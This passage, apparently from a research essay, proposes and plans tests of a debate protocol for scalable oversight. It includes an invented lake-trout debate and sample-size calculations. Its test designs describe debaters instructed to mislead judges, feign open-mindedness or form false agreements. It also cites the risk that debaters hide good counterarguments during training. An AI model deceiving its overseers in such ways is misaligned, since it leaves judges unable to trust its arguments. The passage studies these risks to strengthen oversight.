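The rule on challenges borrows the shifting burden of proof from Wikipedia's verifiability policy. The protocol also needs to limit what counts as a challenge, because a model can produce endless complaints about emphasis and tone. According to Wikipedia's page on verifiability challenges, an editor challenges a statement by expressing concern that it is unverifiable, original research or wrong. Complaints about neutrality, style or level of detail do not count. As an exception, the protocol lets debaters challenge important omissions, because these can make an accurate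 quotation misleading.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment with AI, which was designed to compare models on mathematics too difficult for people to mark. An answer counts as correct unless a critic can point to a specific fault that a person can check without understanding the whole solution, such as a counterexample to one step. A panel of models votes on each criticism, and people decide when the panel is split. The researchers drop any case that people can't settle.

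The resulting rankings of eight models were stable and stayed consistent when weaker models replaced people as the final judges. This suggests that a weak judge can rule on narrow challenges. But Marro and colleagues were ranking models, so they did not test whether the rule helps a judge choose the right answer more often. An answer that survives may still contain an error that no critic found.

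Their critics can also object that an answer omits too much explanation for anyone to check it in the time available, and the answer fails if the objection succeeds. The debate protocol applies the same rule to individual claims, which makes it harder to win with an obfuscated argument. However, judges will sometimes disregard a true claim because its explanation is too long or too difficult.

A debater that doesn't answer a challenge to a claim loses that claim, but isn't treated as conceding the whole answer. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors similarly cannot always assume that someone who stops replying agrees.

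### An invented debate about Lake Venn

Suppose a judge who knows nothing about fish has to decide whether parasites from the salmon farm or warmer water caused most of the decline in Lake Venn's trout between 1998 and 2003. The correct answer is parasites. The debaters can read all the research on the lake, but the judge sees only what they quote.

**Opening answers and support.** Debater A answers "parasites" with 75% probability, and Debater B answers "warmer water" with 70%. B's main claim is that temperature controls the number of trout in the lake. To support it, B quotes a review: "Summer water temperature predicted annual catches better than any other factor." The program finds this sentence in the review, so the quotation stays. A labels its first claim as an inference: "The decline began when the farm opened, so the farm probably caused it."

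A challenges the quotation: "That sentence describes 1970 to 1997. The next one reads, 'After 1998 this relationship disappeared.'" The program confirms that quotation too. B quoted the review accurately but gave a false impression of what it found. Wikipedia's essay on cherrypicking, which does not bind editors, tells them to include significant qualifying information from the same source. The debate protocol makes this a requirement, so B has to repair its claim and limits it to the years before 1998. The claim is now accurate but no longer helps to explain the decline.

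B challenges A's inference by quoting the official measurements, which show that the lake's summer temperature also rose sharply in 1998. The timing fits both explanations equally well, so A withdraws the inference.

The debaters agree on this statement of the crux: "The disagreement depends on whether trout also declined in nearby lakes that warmed as much but had no salmon farm." A says it would change its answer if trout declined similarly in those lakes, and B says it would change its answer if trout numbers there were stable. The judge can follow this comparison without knowing how parasites or warm water harm trout.

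**Concession.** A quotes a second review: "In three neighbouring lakes with the same warming and no farms, catches remained stable." B looks for contrary evidence, finds none, and concedes: "I now answer 'parasites', because the same warming did not reduce catches in the other lakes. Ruiz's paper does not discuss those lakes."

**The outside challenger.** Both debaters now support the same answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the judge accepted almost every such agreement, so an agreement trap would mislead the judge at this stage. The new model objects: "Catches don't directly measure the number of trout. Fishing licences fell from 1,000 to 800 over these years, so fewer people may have been fishing."

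A replies that annual catches fell from 8,000 to 4,000, while the catch per licence fell from 8 to 5, or about 38%. The challenger was right that the halved catch exaggerates the decline. But a large decline remains, and the objection gives no reason to blame warmer water for it.

**The conduct check.** The moderator records that B left out a qualifying sentence but imposes no penalty, because it can't tell whether the omission was a mistake or an attempt to mislead. If B left out qualifying sentences in 200 of its next 1,000 debates, the supervisor would have good reason to investigate. The judge doesn't need this record, because A's challenge has already corrected the claim.

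The judge writes the decision: "I think there is an 85% chance that parasites caused the decline. I relied on the comparison with three neighbouring lakes, which nobody challenged. The quotation about temperature does not cover the period of the decline. The exact size of the decline is uncertain."

The outcome would be different if the challenger had found that wardens restocked the neighbouring lakes with young trout every year. Restocking could hide the effect of warmer water. If neither debater could find a comparison without this problem, the judge should write "unresolved".

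A judge might also know about the restocking when no debater has mentioned it. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions warns against a "supervote", in which a closer puts their own reasoning above that of the participants. But ignoring a relevant fact could make it harder to reach the truth, so the protocol lets the judge raise it as a question and rely on it only after the debaters have had a chance to reply.

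### How to test it

The first experiment should compare the full protocol to ordinary debate with assigned answers. Debaters in both conditions should have the same search tools and the same total word limit. Otherwise the full protocol might do better just because its judges read more.

Much of the design can come from Carro and colleagues, including one exchange per judge and balanced starting beliefs. They also prepared two versions of each debate, with the arguments in opposite orders, in case judges favoured whichever came first. The new experiment should use questions that experts have checked and assign judges to the two conditions at random.

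For the main comparison, one debater would be honest and the other would be told to make the judge accept the false answer. In the full protocol, the misleading debater could pretend to be open-minded and try to talk the honest one into conceding. Researchers should also run debates between two honest debaters, to see how often the rules hinder a correct answer. Debates between two misleading debaters would show whether the outside challenger can expose a false agreement.

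Accuracy alone could be deceptive when debaters choose their own answers. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, give the example of a judge who believes whatever a model says. If the model tells the truth 90% of the time, the judge will be right 90% of the time without having supervised anything. They recommend measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

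agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability the judge assigns to the model's answer when the model argues for the true answer, and p₂ is the probability when it argues for the false one. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with a calculator that only the debaters could use. Debate gave truthful models the largest advantage, while consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Adding turns to the debates made no significant difference. An eight-step protocol may therefore add nothing on easy questions, so a fair test needs harder ones.

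Telling a model to mislead is an imperfect test of how a model with its own reasons for misleading would behave. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes one danger this test would miss. During training, debaters might avoid certain good counterarguments because they don't want people to learn about them. If neither debater ever uses such an argument, training can't reward it, and the debates might look healthy. The experiment could still show whether the rules help against a model openly trying to win.

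### How many judges?

Human judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right about 58% of the time after an ordinary debate. Suppose the full protocol would raise this to 68%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of judges needed in each condition is then:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.63 × 0.37) + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.68 × 0.32)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 365

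The 0.63 is the average of the two accuracies, and 0.37 is the error rate. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% two-sided test and the 80% power. The two conditions together need about 730 people, compared with 507 in all five conditions of the earlier study. With only 92 judges per condition, the size of that study's main debate group, researchers would miss a real 10-point improvement about 70% of the time.

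The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, so ten judgments from one person can't be treated as if they came from ten people. Two people who read the same debate may also make the same mistake. Researchers should therefore use as many different questions as they can, use the same questions in both conditions, and account for any remaining correlation between judgments in their analysis.

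If the full protocol does better, the next step is to remove one rule at a time to find out why. This requires many more people, because a single rule probably has a smaller effect than the whole set. Detecting a fall from 68% to 63% takes about 1,420 judgments per condition, so comparing the full protocol with four reduced versions would take about 7,100 people.

Researchers could first screen the rules with model judges, which are much cheaper than human judges. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 model judgments. But debate helped their human judges more reliably than their model judges, so people would still have to confirm any promising result.

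Some rules also depend on each other. If debaters can't concede, the outside challenger will have little to do unless both debaters start with the same answer. The most useful reduced version keeps concessions but drops the challenger, because it would show how many agreement traps the challenger catches.

### What to measure, and what would count against the protocol

Researchers should record four outcomes:

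- **Accuracy:** how often the judge gives the correct answer a probability above 50%, including in cases marked "unresolved".
- **Calibration:** the average squared error of the judge's probabilities. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and lower scores are better.
- **Time:** how long the judge, the moderator and anyone else involved spend on each case.
- **Unresolved cases:** how often the judge declines to choose, and how accurate the remaining decisions are.

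They should also plant faulty claims and track what happens to them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes between a check that lets a false claim pass and a person who does the check incorrectly. If judges accept a misleading quotation because its missing context is in another document, the protocol needs a better check. If the context is on the screen and they don't read it, the judges need clearer instructions or more time.

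With 365 judges per condition, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 7 percentage points. If the full protocol scored less than 3 points higher than ordinary debate, that would be strong evidence against a 10-point improvement. A clear fall in the agent score difference would be worse, since it would mean that the rules help misleading debaters more than honest ones. This could happen, perhaps, because a false concession or a well-chosen quotation makes a liar look reasonable.

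The protocol would also fail if its apparent success came from avoiding hard questions. Buhl and colleagues accept that a debate protocol may sometimes return no answer, but say it isn't very useful if this happens too often. Suppose judges using the full protocol resolved 30% of cases and were right in 75% of them. That would be about the same result that Carro and colleagues got from ordinary debates, some followed by group discussion, by keeping only the judges' most confident answers. A fair comparison would keep the same share of cases from each condition.

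Judging time also matters. If the full protocol took three times as long to judge, three people could judge an ordinary debate in the same total time. If each is right 58% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 62% of the time. The full protocol would therefore be worth the extra time at 68% accuracy, but not at 61%.

If the first test succeeds, later tests should use a larger gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger. If the new protocol's advantage disappeared as the debaters improved, it would be of little use for supervising the strongest systems, where people most need help.
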